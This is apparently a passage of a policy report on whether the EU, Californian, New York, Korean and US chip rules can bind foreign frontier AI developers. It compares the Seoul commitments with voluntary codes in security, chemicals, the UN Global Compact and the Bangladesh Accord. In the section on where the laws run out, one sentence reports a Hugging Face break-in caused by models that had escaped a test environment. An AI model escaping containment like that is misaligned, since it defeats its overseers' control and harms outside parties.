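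But the code's list of signatories understates the law's reach, because a company that refuses the code still has to obey the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that such a company must demonstrate compliance by other means. Meta, for example, declined to sign in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, but it remains as liable to fines as OpenAI. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The accusation is partly right, since a company can freely choose between the code and other evidence of compliance but must meet the Act's duties either way.

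Signing the Seoul pledge also doesn't predict signing the European code. IBM and Mistral never published the frameworks they promised in Seoul, but both signed the code, which is backed by a regulator. Either company may have no model large enough for the code's safety chapter to apply, in which case signing that chapter required little of the company.

### California, New York and a threshold that models slip under

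SB 53 covers any person who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, according to the National Law Review, and the definition has no location requirement. But California courts can enforce the law only against defendants over whom they have jurisdiction. They have jurisdiction over OpenAI, which is headquartered in San Francisco. To sue a foreign developer, the attorney general would probably have to show that it had deliberately done business in California, and would then need to find assets from which to collect a fine. California does not require foreign developers to appoint a representative.

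SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations turned out to be a bigger problem than jurisdiction. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 had used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the first training run. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's figure does too, so the two numbers are comparable.

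SB 53 may still apply to Anthropic. Training one model above the law's threshold is enough to make the company a frontier developer, and a commenter in the same discussion thinks its largest models may well be above it. But the duties to publish a report with each new model and to report incidents apply only to models above the threshold. They therefore don't cover many of the models from this leading company, even though the law is meant for the most capable models in the world.

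Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, drew the same conclusion. In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he notes that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs since June 2026. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he thinks its training is more efficient. He also wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

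Foreign developers' models can also fall below the laws' thresholds for training computation. Z.ai reported that GLM-5, which it released in February 2026, uses 40 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A common rule of thumb is to multiply these two numbers by each other and then by six, which gives about 6.8 × 10^24 operations before any reinforcement learning. This is roughly two-thirds of the EU's threshold and a fifteenth of the one in California's SB 53. GLM-5.3, the model with strong hacking abilities, may have used more, but it would have needed about fifteen times as much as GLM-5 to come under SB 53.

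Other measures have gaps too. Kaplan considers limits based on pretraining loss, which shows how well a raw model predicts text, but points out that this ignores reinforcement learning, the stage at which models learn to do things like write code. That stage may matter most to an attacker. The EU's approach looks better because it combines an easily checked threshold with a power to designate models that fall below it.

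California may soon change its rules. The first yearly recommendations on SB 53's definitions are due shortly, and the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) argues that the state's choices will affect AI governance around the world. It describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence, in which companies design their own safeguards and government bodies check their claims. If that is right, the missing models mean less evidence as well as less protection.

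New York's amended RAISE Act has nearly the same definition and so the same gap. It covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, which would include a foreign chatbot with users in Manhattan. Even its maximum fine for a repeat violation would be only 0.01% of revenue for a company with $30 billion in sales. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as a third state with a law on safety frameworks and incident reporting.

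### South Korea's domestic representative

South Korea's AI Basic Act applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. Like the EU, South Korea requires foreign companies to appoint a local representative, but only if they are large. Under the Act's implementing decree, a company without a Korean office needs one if it has worldwide revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $700 million), Korean AI sales of at least 10 billion won, or an average of at least a million daily users in the country. Yonhap, the Korean news agency, reported in January 2026 that OpenAI and Google met the test.

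The representative submits the company's safety results to the science ministry and helps the company comply, and the company is responsible for the representative's breaches. This gives the ministry a contact in Seoul. But the duty to assess and reduce risks again starts at 10^26 operations, and the decree adds conditions about how advanced and risky the system is. Judging by Kaplan's disclosure, most of the year's Claude models would fall outside the duty.

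A company that fails to appoint a representative can be fined at most 30 million won under the Act. A competent representative would cost more than that, so the ministry's power to order changes is again the stronger reason to comply.

### Chips as leverage

A government can also put pressure on a company by controlling what it can buy. The best AI chips come from American designers, especially NVIDIA. The United States requires licences to export these chips to many countries, and it claims this power even over chips made in Taiwan because the factories use American technology. The American government can therefore put pressure on developers that sell nothing in the United States.

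G42, the Emirati signatory, shows what such a hold can achieve. In April 2024, a month before the Seoul summit, Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42. The deal included assurances to the American and Emirati governments. The New York Times reported that G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations and accept security protections for the technology it received. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved the sale to G42 of up to 35,000 of NVIDIA's most advanced chips, or their equivalent, subject to security and reporting conditions.

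The assurances did mention safe development in general terms. Microsoft described a binding agreement to follow best practice for secure, trusted and responsible AI. The text is not public, but the terms that officials and reporters have described concern China, theft and who may use the chips. Nobody has described a term that required G42 to set a threshold or hold back a dangerous model.

G42 nevertheless published the most complete framework outside North America, and wrote it while negotiating for American chips. It may have wanted to look responsible to Washington, in which case American control over chips led to safety practices that nobody had demanded. But the Seoul deadline explains the timing equally well, and other companies that need NVIDIA's chips, such as Mistral, published no framework.

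In August 2025, NVIDIA and AMD agreed to give the American government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China, and in December Trump allowed sales of a stronger chip there in return for 25%. Licence conditions have also aimed to keep chips away from the Chinese military. Neither the deals nor the licence conditions required safety testing by the developers who would use the chips.

American chip policy came closest to a Seoul commitment with a control on model weights, which the Seoul signatories had promised to protect. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations and set security standards for places that stored them. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final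 Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a new rule has now formally removed most of it, including the control on weights.

That new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, closes a gap in the chip controls. Chinese companies that could not import advanced chips had been renting them in data centres abroad. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American buyers.

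"Significant" means more than 12 million units on a scale that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An NVIDIA H100, a 2022 chip, scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them. Running at 40% of their top speed for 16-bit calculations, 760 chips would take about a year to perform 10^25 operations and more than ten years to perform 10^26. The licence requirement therefore reaches companies that rent far less computing power than would bring them under California's law. Data centres that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence.

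The Commerce Department bureau that issues the licences says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions and to protect national security (BIS, 2026). Its announcement does not mention how Chinese developers test their models or what safeguards they use.

The Commerce Department could in principle grant a Chinese company a licence for a limited amount of computing power abroad, on condition that it publish a framework and let outsiders test its models. But such conditions work only if the company can gain by complying. G42 removed Chinese equipment and got chips. Publishing a framework would not get Zhipu off the Entity List, so for Zhipu the export controls are closer to a punishment than an offer. The controls may also make the compute thresholds less useful, because a company short of chips has good reason to learn how to build strong models with fewer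 operations.

### Four firms under the same laws

Suppose that in January 2027, OpenAI, Mistral, G42 and Zhipu each offer their strongest model online to customers in Europe, California, New York and South Korea. The table shows what would follow.

| | OpenAI (United States) | Mistral (France) | G42 (UAE) | Zhipu (China) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Covered; has an Irish subsidiary | Covered at home | Covered; must appoint a representative | Covered; must appoint a representative |
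| EU systemic-risk duties | Yes | Above 10^25, or if designated | Above 10^25, or if designated | Above 10^25, or if designated |
| EU code | Signed in full | Signed in full | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| California and New York | Covered, with the heavier duties | Only after training a model above 10^26 | Only after training a model above 10^26 | Only after training a model above 10^26 |
| South Korea | Covered; must have a representative | Covered; representative only if large enough | Covered; representative only if large enough | Covered; representative only if large enough |
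| American chip controls | Free to buy at home | Few obstacles in France | Needs licences, has obtained some | On the Entity List; foreign data centres need a licence to serve it at scale |
| What a regulator could take | Large sales and staff in most territories | Its home business | Some sales, and future chips | Little outside China |

The first row supports the claim that one legislature can write rules for all four firms. The last row shows why those rules would matter much more to some firms than to others. To escape European law, OpenAI would have to give up a large business, and Mistral would have to leave the EU. G42 probably has more to fear from the American licensing office than from the AI Office in Brussels, since it could manage without European customers but not easily without chips.

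Zhipu has the most freedom. Its model may fall below all the computing thresholds, in which case the EU would first have to designate it. If the Commission then fined Zhipu €15 million and Zhipu refused to pay, a Chinese court would be unlikely to collect the money. The Commission could ask European companies to stop offering Zhipu's service, but Zhipu would only lose some sales and would not change how it trains its models.

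### Where the laws run out

A foreign company can escape these laws in practice without breaking them, or break them without much consequence.

The EU's duties cover a model on its way to the European market, including its training, but generally not one that a company builds purely for its own internal work. This exemption makes less sense now that a model can harm people outside the company without being sold, as happened in the Hugging Face break-in, where the harm came from models that had got out of a test environment. California does better because it requires large developers to send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state, but only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

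A developer in Beijing that posts an open-weight model for download comes under the EU's rules if Europeans can download it. But a withdrawal order would affect only the original, not the copies people have already downloaded, many of them outside Europe. If the developer clearly excludes the EU from its licence, the Commission's guidelines treat a company that builds the model into a product for Europeans as the responsible developer. A small firm in Lisbon could then be responsible for the dangers of a model it did not train and can't fully inspect.

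Companies with no assets in a territory can refuse to pay fines imposed there. Clearview AI, an American company that sells facial recognition to police forces, has no office in the EU. Data-protection authorities in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands have fined it about €90 million in total for collecting Europeans' photographs without consent. Clearview has maintained that European law doesn't apply to it. In response, the Dutch authority considered holding the company's directors personally liable.

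DeepSeek made a similar argument in January 2025, when the Italian data-protection authority asked what the company did with users' data. It replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not cover it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. The regulator did not need China's help to impose this sanction, because Apple and Google have business in Europe that they could lose. But people could still download DeepSeek's weights, and nothing suggests that the order changed how the company built its next model.

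Some companies withhold or delay products in a market without being ordered to. Meta's licence for Llama 4, a family of open models it released in April 2025, barred people and companies based in the EU from using them because the models could process images as well as text. Anthropic opened its Claude chatbot to Europeans in May 2024, ten months after Americans got it. A company's absence at least protects residents when the rule concerns privacy, but it achieves almost nothing when the rule concerns pathogens, because a novice in another country can still use the model to make one and the disease can spread to Europe.

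### When a local law changes conduct everywhere

Companies often apply European rules outside Europe. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, called this the Brussels effect, and in *The Brussels Effect* (2020) she set out five conditions for it. The market must be too large to give up. The regulator must be able to enforce the rules, and the rules must be stricter than elsewhere. They must concern something that can't easily move away, such as consumers. It must also be impractical or too expensive for a company to do one thing in Europe and another everywhere else.

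The last condition matters most for AI safety. Suppose a company earns 100 a year in Europe, in any currency, and a new European law requires a safety test. Complying would cost 10 if the company tests the one model it sells everywhere, and 40 if it trains and tests a separate model for Europe. It will test the one model, so the law will also benefit people in Brazil. A labelling rule might cost 10 to apply worldwide and 2 to apply in Europe alone, so the company will label its output only in Europe. If even the cheapest way to comply with a rule cost more than 100, the company would leave the European market.

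In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung emphasized the stage of development at which a company would have to split its product. A late change, such as a filter on the finished chatbot, is cheap to make for one region, but an early change, such as different training data, in effect means building two products. They expected parts of the AI Act to spread beyond the EU for this reason.

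Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution was more doubtful. In *The EU AI Act will have global impact, but a limited Brussels Effect* (2022), he argued that companies could adapt much AI software to local rules fairly easily and would do so. He was writing mainly about uses such as hiring and credit, before the Act covered general-purpose models in detail, and his argument seems stronger for those uses than for training a frontier model. It also applies to many safeguards on a finished model, since a company could run a strict filter against requests about pathogens in Europe and a looser one in India.

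Marco Almada and Anca Radu raised a different objection in *The Brussels Side-Effect* (2024). The AI Act borrows much of its method from product-safety law, which they think protects fundamental rights poorly, so countries that copied the Act would copy this weakness too. South Korea's law, with its risk categories and local representatives, suggests that countries do copy the Act, though Korean legislators also had their own bills and earlier rules on representatives to draw on.

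Bradford's conditions suggest that the Act's influence should spread unevenly. Companies assess a model's dangers, guard its weights and write a framework once for the whole world, so a European duty to do these things should change their conduct everywhere. The Act should have less effect abroad on filters, labels and release dates. The Future of Life Institute found that five large American developers expanded their frameworks as legal deadlines approached, which fits this pattern, although California's deadline came at about the same time and could account for some of the change.

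The weakest condition is the regulator's capacity. A company will reorganise its testing if an inspector may come, but 36 people can't carry out frequent inspections. Bradford's account also assumes that companies decide by comparing costs, whereas the American government has treated the code as an attack on American companies. If it threatened tariffs whenever the Commission fined one of them, the Commission might hesitate to enforce rules that the companies had already accepted.

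Market access gives the EU real leverage over perhaps twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories: the nine that signed the code in full or in part, plus Meta, NVIDIA and Samsung, which all sell a great deal in Europe. The other eight are Inflection AI, Magic, Naver, G42, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. South Korea can bind Naver, and California or New York could reach the two American start-ups, Inflection AI and Magic, if they ever trained large enough models. A foreign pledge can reach the remaining five companies, all from China and the United Arab Emirates, which no foreign market regulator is likely to reach. Only one of these, G42, has published a framework.

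## Cross-border company pledges in other industries

Other industries make it easier to judge how much a cross-border pledge can achieve. Companies in them have signed voluntary codes since the 1980s, and researchers have had time to measure what some of those companies did afterward.

### Private security: from signatures to certificates

The closest match to the Seoul commitments is a code of conduct for private security companies. In 2007, guards from Blackwater, an American company that protected US diplomats, killed 17 Iraqi civilians in Baghdad's Nisour Square. Iraqi courts could not try them, and it was unclear how far American criminal law applied to such contractors abroad. Switzerland championed the code, and governments, companies and campaign groups spent two years negotiating it. On 10 November 2010, 58 companies signed the International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service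 Providers near Geneva, according to *A ground-breaking initiative turns 10* (2020) by DCAF, a Geneva centre that works on the governance of security forces and supported the talks. Most of the first signatories were British or American, but Canadian, Ghanaian and Saudi companies also signed (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Signature of an International Code of Conduct for Private Security Providers*).

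As in Seoul, a government brokered promises from firms, most of which it could not regulate, about severe harms, and no state had to ratify anything. The list of signatories grew much faster than Seoul's. *The International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers* (Clapham, Jerbi and colleagues, 2013) records 708 signatories by September 2013.

The organisers set up an association that year to oversee the code (ICoCA's *About Us*). Companies that wanted to belong had to apply, pay fees, and accept monitoring and a complaints procedure, and the number taking part fell sharply.

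| Date | Companies | What they had done |
|---|---|---|
| November 2010 | 58 | Signed the code |
| September 2013 | 708 | Signed the code |
| Some time after September 2013 | 147 | Joined the association |
| October 2017 | 101 | Joined the association; 9 had certificates |
| November 2025 | 177 | 85 had certificates, 22 were working towards one, 70 were affiliates |

The figure of 147 comes from an undated Business & Human Rights Resource Centre notice, *Norway joins the ICoCA as a government member*, so at most about one signatory in five had joined when it was published. Some of the others may have closed or merged, but many were evidently willing to sign a code without paying for someone to check on them.

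Membership was still fragile in 2017. ICoCA's *Membership Update August* (2017) shows that 23 companies had joined since the previous September and 23 had left. That year the members limited companies without a certificate to two years of membership while they worked towards one (ICoCA's *Approved Amendment to the Code of Conduct*). To get a certificate, a company must pass an independent audit against a recognised standard for managing security work.

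The tougher rule did not shrink the association for long. According to ICoCA's *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025), company membership has grown by nearly 18% a year since 2022. The share of companies with certificates rose from 9% in 2017 to 48% in 2025, and the number of countries where companies are headquartered rose from 35 to 56. The association is still only a quarter of the size of the 2013 list of 708 signatories. The 85 certified companies would achieve as much as those signatories did if each changed its conduct about eight times as much as the average signatory, which would not be hard if most signatories changed nothing.

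### The buyer who insists

Large customers probably explain much of this growth. The US State Department hires companies to guard its diplomats through its Worldwide Protective Services programme. According to an ICoCA case study, the department said in 2013 that bidders for the next contract would have to belong to the association, provided the code made progress and attracted enough of the industry. By 2020 the requirement also covered subcontractors, according to a contract notice reposted by SAM Daily (2020). A guard company that left the association could therefore lose its place in a programme whose current contracts run until 2031.

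The association's case study is unclear about when companies were members. It implies that four companies failed to win renewed contracts because they were not members, but it also says some successful contractors joined in 2022 or 2023, after they had won the work. The department may have enforced its rule loosely, or the case study may have mixed up companies with their successors. Either way, companies that join after winning a contract probably do so because of it.

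Buzatu's *Towards an International Code of Conduct for Private Security Providers* describes private clients, as well as states, writing the code into their contracts. Buzatu led the drafting of the code, so she has a stake in its success, but the mechanism is easy to understand. Although the code itself remains voluntary, once a customer puts it into a contract, a company that breaks it is in breach of contract and can lose the customer.

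Governments also buy AI, and they could copy the State Department by requiring suppliers to have published the framework promised in Seoul. This rule would put some pressure on a company like Mistral, which wants government customers in Europe. It would have very little effect on Zhipu unless the Chinese government imposed it.

### What the association can show

The association's own numbers are better evidence of how it supervises companies than of how those companies behave. In 2025 it received nine complaints against security companies and had seven active compliance concerns. Its annual report records no terminations that year, but ICoCA's *Membership Update Q1 2025* (2025) lists one, and ICoCA's *Membership Update Q4 2024* (2025) lists three in the previous quarter. Perhaps the annual report leaves out companies that the association dropped for routine reasons such as unpaid fees. Still,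 the association does remove companies, which nobody can do to a Seoul signatory.

The association's inspectors also visit sites. In December 2024 they went to the North Mara gold mine in Tanzania after United Nations experts alleged human rights violations there. They talked to guards, managers, police and local residents, and found no credible evidence against the certified security company guarding the mine. They did not investigate the police, so they could not clear the mine's security as a whole. The association gave its detailed report to the security company and the mine's owner.

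The case is good evidence that a pledge can acquire a working system of checks without a treaty, but weaker evidence that the checks improved conduct. It does not show that certified guards shoot fewer people than uncertified ones. Showing that would require records of abuses by members and non-members, from before and after the members joined, in places where such records are poor.

The system is also cheap, with the association spending about 2 million Swiss francs in 2024. Governments provided just over half of its income and company dues nearly two-fifths. It still ran a deficit that halved its reserves. A body of that size for the Seoul pledges would cost less than many AI developers spend on a single training run, so cost is very unlikely to be the reason nobody has created one.

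### Responsible Care without outside checks

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is older, and its results are much easier to measure because American factories have to report their toxic emissions. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop call it probably the world's leading voluntary environmental programme for a single industry. By 2000, chemical industries in 45 countries had their own versions. The studies described here all measure its effects in the United States, so they test how well the programme's design works rather than how well it reaches firms in other countries.

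The American chemical industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care in October 1989, five years after gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member had to take part. The programme had ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices, including pollution prevention and emergency planning, but it set no limits on emissions. Companies set their own targets, much as Seoul signatories set their own thresholds. Each year, the chemical companies assessed their own progress, and their chief executives signed the results.

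*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested two opposing predictions about a programme like this. One was that peer pressure, shared expertise and meetings between executives would make members cleaner even without penalties. The other was that companies would use membership to hide poor performance, since outsiders could no longer tell a careful company from a careless one.

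King and Lenox used emissions reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies. The programme grew from 130 companies in 1990 to 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous substances counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given line of business would normally emit. A plant that emitted more than this counted as dirty for its type, and a company's score was the average for its plants, weighted by size. Finally, they compared how quickly members and non-members improved from year to year.

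Members improved more slowly than non-members in the main models. They had also been dirtier to begin with, because companies with high emissions for their type were more likely to take part. A similar pattern could affect comparisons between Seoul signatories and other AI developers. The signatories may not be the more careful companies, since a company with a bad record may have more need of the reputation that comes with signing.

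The finding that members did worse is less certain than the finding that they did no better. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That method relies mainly on companies that joined or left during the period, and there were few of them. King and Lenox therefore urged caution about claiming that the programme did harm.

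The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, members improved at about their old pace while non-members improved faster than before, possibly because campaigners turned their attention to companies outside the programme. If so, Responsible Care did some good by putting pressure on non-members, but anyone who looked only at members' achievements would have missed this and given members too much credit.

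By the time of the study, the association had not expelled any member for failing to follow the codes. One of its board members described its approach as a velvet glove with no iron fist. King and Lenox noted that competition law often limits the penalties that rival companies can impose on each other. AI developers that wanted to police one another would face the same legal problem.

### Accidents, and what certification added

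Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) found a more favourable result in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*. They studied 2,963 chemical plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that taking part in Responsible Care prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. They used differences in regulatory pressure over pollution to separate the programme's effect from the effect of which companies chose to join. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, they found a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which is roughly 15% if both estimates start from the same accident rate.

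Even 15% is worth having, and it came before the programme required any outside checks. The programme may have worked better on accidents than on pollution because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas neighbours suffer much of the harm from toxic emissions. By the same logic, a voluntary AI pledge should work best on something like protecting model weights, since a developer suffers directly if a rival steals them, and worst on holding back a profitable model whose dangers fall mostly on other people.

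From 2005 the American programme made outside certification compulsory. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions, on average. A 2013 draft of that study, cited by Berliner and Prakash (2014) in *“Bluewashing” the Firm?*, had found that members started to pollute less than non-members once the checks began. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, looked at 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

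Two insignificant results do not prove that certification achieved nothing, but they weaken the case that auditors make pledges effective. The most likely reason for the results is that auditors can only check what a company has promised. If a company promises to have a procedure for reducing waste, an auditor can confirm that the procedure exists even if waste has not fallen. The Joint Commitment's requirement for outside auditors has a similar weakness, because the auditors will assess controls that the companies designed.

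The chemical industry still presents the audits as a strength. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) says nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo them and reports a 6% cut in hazardous air pollutants since 2017. Without figures for non-members, nobody can tell whether the programme caused the cut.

King and Lenox thought that self-regulation in American nuclear power had worked better, and they credited the backing of a regulator. The industry's own institute inspects power stations, and had twice shared its findings with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. The comparison is loose because the nuclear industry also had far fewer companies and less competition, but King later reached a similar view about self-regulation in general. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*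 reports his conclusion that effective programmes rely on campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and that impartial checks help. If pledges work partly because a law could follow, a government that rules out legislation may weaken the pledges it prefers.

### Very broad and very light

The UN Global Compact, launched in July 2000, had the widest reach of the pledges in this section. It asks companies to support ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. By 2013 it had 7,500 corporate signatories in more than 135 countries.

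Joining the UN Global Compact required a letter from the chief executive. Members then had to report on their progress each year. The Compact expelled 99 companies in the first half of 2013 for failing to report, but nobody checked whether the reports were true, so a company was unlikely to be expelled for submitting a flattering report about bad factories.

The Compact deliberately set a low bar. Georg Kell, who ran it, said this let companies with serious problems join the conversation and learn from others. Another defence, from an interview published by the Great Transition Initiative, is that about ninety countries have corrupt or weak governments, so binding rules would go unenforced there anyway. That argument is reasonable for a mine or a garment factory in a failing state, but it doesn't apply well to frontier AI, because the six home governments of the Seoul signatories can all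 enforce rules against their own companies when they choose to.

Berliner and Prakash tested the Compact's effect on 2,950 large American companies over the period 2000 to 2010. They used ratings that list each company's strengths and concerns separately. Strengths included recycling programmes and human rights policies, which are fairly cheap to adopt. Concerns included hazardous waste, substantial emissions and labour controversies in the supply chain, which cost much more to fix.

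The study compared how each member's ratings changed after it joined with how other companies' ratings changed over the same years. Members' strengths rose by about 1.45 standard deviations more than non-members' did, but their concerns also rose by about 0.71 more. Members had adopted more policies, and their records on problems that are expensive to fix had become worse. In a narrower comparison with companies of similar size, profit and industry, the differences were 0.89 and 0.36.

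Only 42 of the 2,950 companies were members, so a few bad years at a few large firms could greatly affect the results. A company might also join because it expects a scandal. The researchers tried to rule this out by using membership among other firms in the same sector to predict whether a company would join. That helps less if the whole sector is coming under attack, because the same controversy could lead a company's rivals to join and also damage the company's own rating. The evidence that membership didn't improve companies' conduct is stronger than the evidence that it made their conduct worse.

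Other researchers have judged the Compact more favourably. Berliner and Prakash summarise a 2010 study in which Patrick Bernhagen and Neil Mitchell compared members and non-members among the world's 2,000 largest companies. Members were more likely to have human rights policies and to appear on a list of the most sustainable corporations. Another group of researchers found that, among the largest car makers and utilities, members were more likely to publish reports that met an international standard.

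These results conflict less than they seem to, because Berliner and Prakash also found members adopting measures such as policies and reports. The favourable studies did not measure pollution or abuses directly, and did not adjust for the possibility that the companies that joined already had such policies. The Seoul signatories show the same division, having found it much easier to publish a framework than to keep a promise to pause.

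### A contract in Bangladesh

On 24 April 2013, the eight-storey Rana Plaza building collapsed near Dhaka, Bangladesh, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Western clothing companies had been sending auditors to Bangladeshi factories for years under their own voluntary codes. Within weeks of the collapse, some of those companies signed a different kind of agreement.

The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh was a five-year contract between clothing companies and trade unions. More than 200 companies from over twenty countries eventually joined, including H&M of Sweden, Inditex of Spain and Primark of Ireland. No government had to sign. Companies joined voluntarily, but once they did, they owed specific duties to the unions.

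The companies paid for independent engineers to inspect their suppliers' factories, and the Accord published the results for each factory. Each company had to require its suppliers to make repairs, help ensure they could afford the work, and stop buying from any that refused. A committee with equal numbers of company and union representatives, chaired by the International Labour Organization, heard disputes first. Either side could then take the dispute to arbitration, a private hearing whose decision is final, and ask a court in the company's home country to enforce that decision.

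The engineers inspected more than 1,600 factories and found over 100,000 fire, electrical and structural hazards. By the time the first contract ended in May 2018, the factories had fixed about 85% of the problems from the initial inspections. Many had not finished, especially with expensive work such as fire alarms and structural repairs. But outsiders could see physical changes, such as whether a locked fire exit had been opened, in a way that is impossible with most corporate codes.

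In 2016 the unions also used the arbitration clause to bring cases against two global brands, which they accused of failing to make suppliers repair factories on time and failing to help pay for the work. The Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague administered the cases. Both companies settled, one for $2.3 million, most of which went towards repairs.

Arbitration's share of the progress is harder to determine. Walmart, Gap and other mostly North American companies rejected the Accord, partly because of the legal liability, and set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. It inspected factories and cut off those that failed to improve, but gave unions no comparable right to take companies to arbitration. By the end of 2018 the Alliance reported that its factories had completed 93% of their repairs. The two groups supervised different factories and each kept its own count of repairs,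 so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. Still, they suggest that factories made repairs mainly because of inspections and the threat of losing orders. Arbitration mattered more for the foreign brands, because nothing else in the arrangement could have forced them to pay.

### Between a pledge and a treaty

The Accord was voluntary to join, binding afterwards, and in place within weeks. Its members came from more than three times as many countries as the signatories of the Seoul commitments. It therefore undermines the comparison that defenders of the Seoul commitments tend to make, with a treaty that would take years and might never exist.

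Arbitration could work across borders because the New York Convention of 1958 already requires courts in more than 170 countries to enforce awards made abroad, with a few exceptions. All six home countries of the Seoul signatories belong to the convention, including China and the United Arab Emirates. A Chinese court has no such obligation to enforce a European fine, but it would have to consider enforcing an award under a commercial contract that Zhipu had signed. It could still refuse if it found the award contrary to public policy.

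Five AI developers could sign a contract with a group of large customers and insurers. Each developer would agree to publish a framework by a fixed date, give a named laboratory access to every new frontier model for thirty days before release, and pay a set sum if it released the model sooner. An arbitrator could quite easily decide whether a company had kept those promises, but would struggle to do the same for the transparency clauses in the Seoul commitments, because they leave so much to the company's judgement.

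The hardest part would be finding someone to sign the agreement with the AI companies. The garment unions had members inside the buildings, and the money and motivation to bring a case. The people a dangerous AI model might harm are scattered across the world and don't know that they are the ones at risk. A government testing body could take the unions' place, but a Chinese or American company might refuse to give the British state the right to bring a case against it. Customers and insurers would be less threatening to the companies, but they might care more about their own losses than about a pandemic.

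Companies also have to be willing to sign. Walmart and Gap stayed out of the Accord even after a disaster had put the whole industry under pressure. An AI contract with real penalties would probably attract fewer than twenty signatories at first, and perhaps no Chinese ones. Competition authorities might object if rivals agreed to delay products. Damages would be poor compensation for a catastrophe, so the contract would need to give testers access before release instead of relying on a claim afterwards.

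Governments can still interfere when a pledge is backed by a contract. Bangladeshi factory owners resented the foreign inspectors, and a court in Dhaka ordered the Accord to close its office there in 2018. After long negotiations, a local body that included the factory owners took over the inspections in 2020. The Chinese government could just as easily stop a foreign laboratory from testing a Chinese model.

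### The features that gave pledges force

Across the four cases, pledges with more signatories did not reliably produce better results. The Global Compact had by far the most signatories, but its American members improved mainly where change was cheap. Outside checking seems necessary but not sufficient, since certification did little for Responsible Care. Checking worked best in Bangladesh, where inspectors had specific hazards to look for and a buyer would stop ordering from a factory that ignored them.

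Berliner and Prakash point out that strict monitoring can also drive companies away, and the fall from 708 security companies to 101 supports this. The later recovery suggests that a determined customer can bring many of them back. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument that deeper promises need stronger enforcement also fits the Accord, which called for more money from companies than the other three and was the only one under which an outsider could take them to arbitration.

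| Feature | Security code | Responsible Care | Global Compact | Bangladesh Accord | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checking | Yes, through certification and monitoring | Only from 2005 in the United States | No | Yes, by independent engineers | No; firms may invite it |
| A buyer or partner who insists | Yes, including the US State Department | Weak; the trade association requires it of members | No | Yes, brands for factories and unions for brands | No |
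| Expulsion | Yes | Possible, but unused in its first decade | Yes, for failing to report | Factories lost orders; brands faced arbitration | No |
| Binding arbitration | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Measured effect on conduct | Unknown | None found on emissions; fewer accidents in one study | More policies, no fewer serious problems | About 85% of initial hazards fixed in five years | Twelve of twenty published frameworks |
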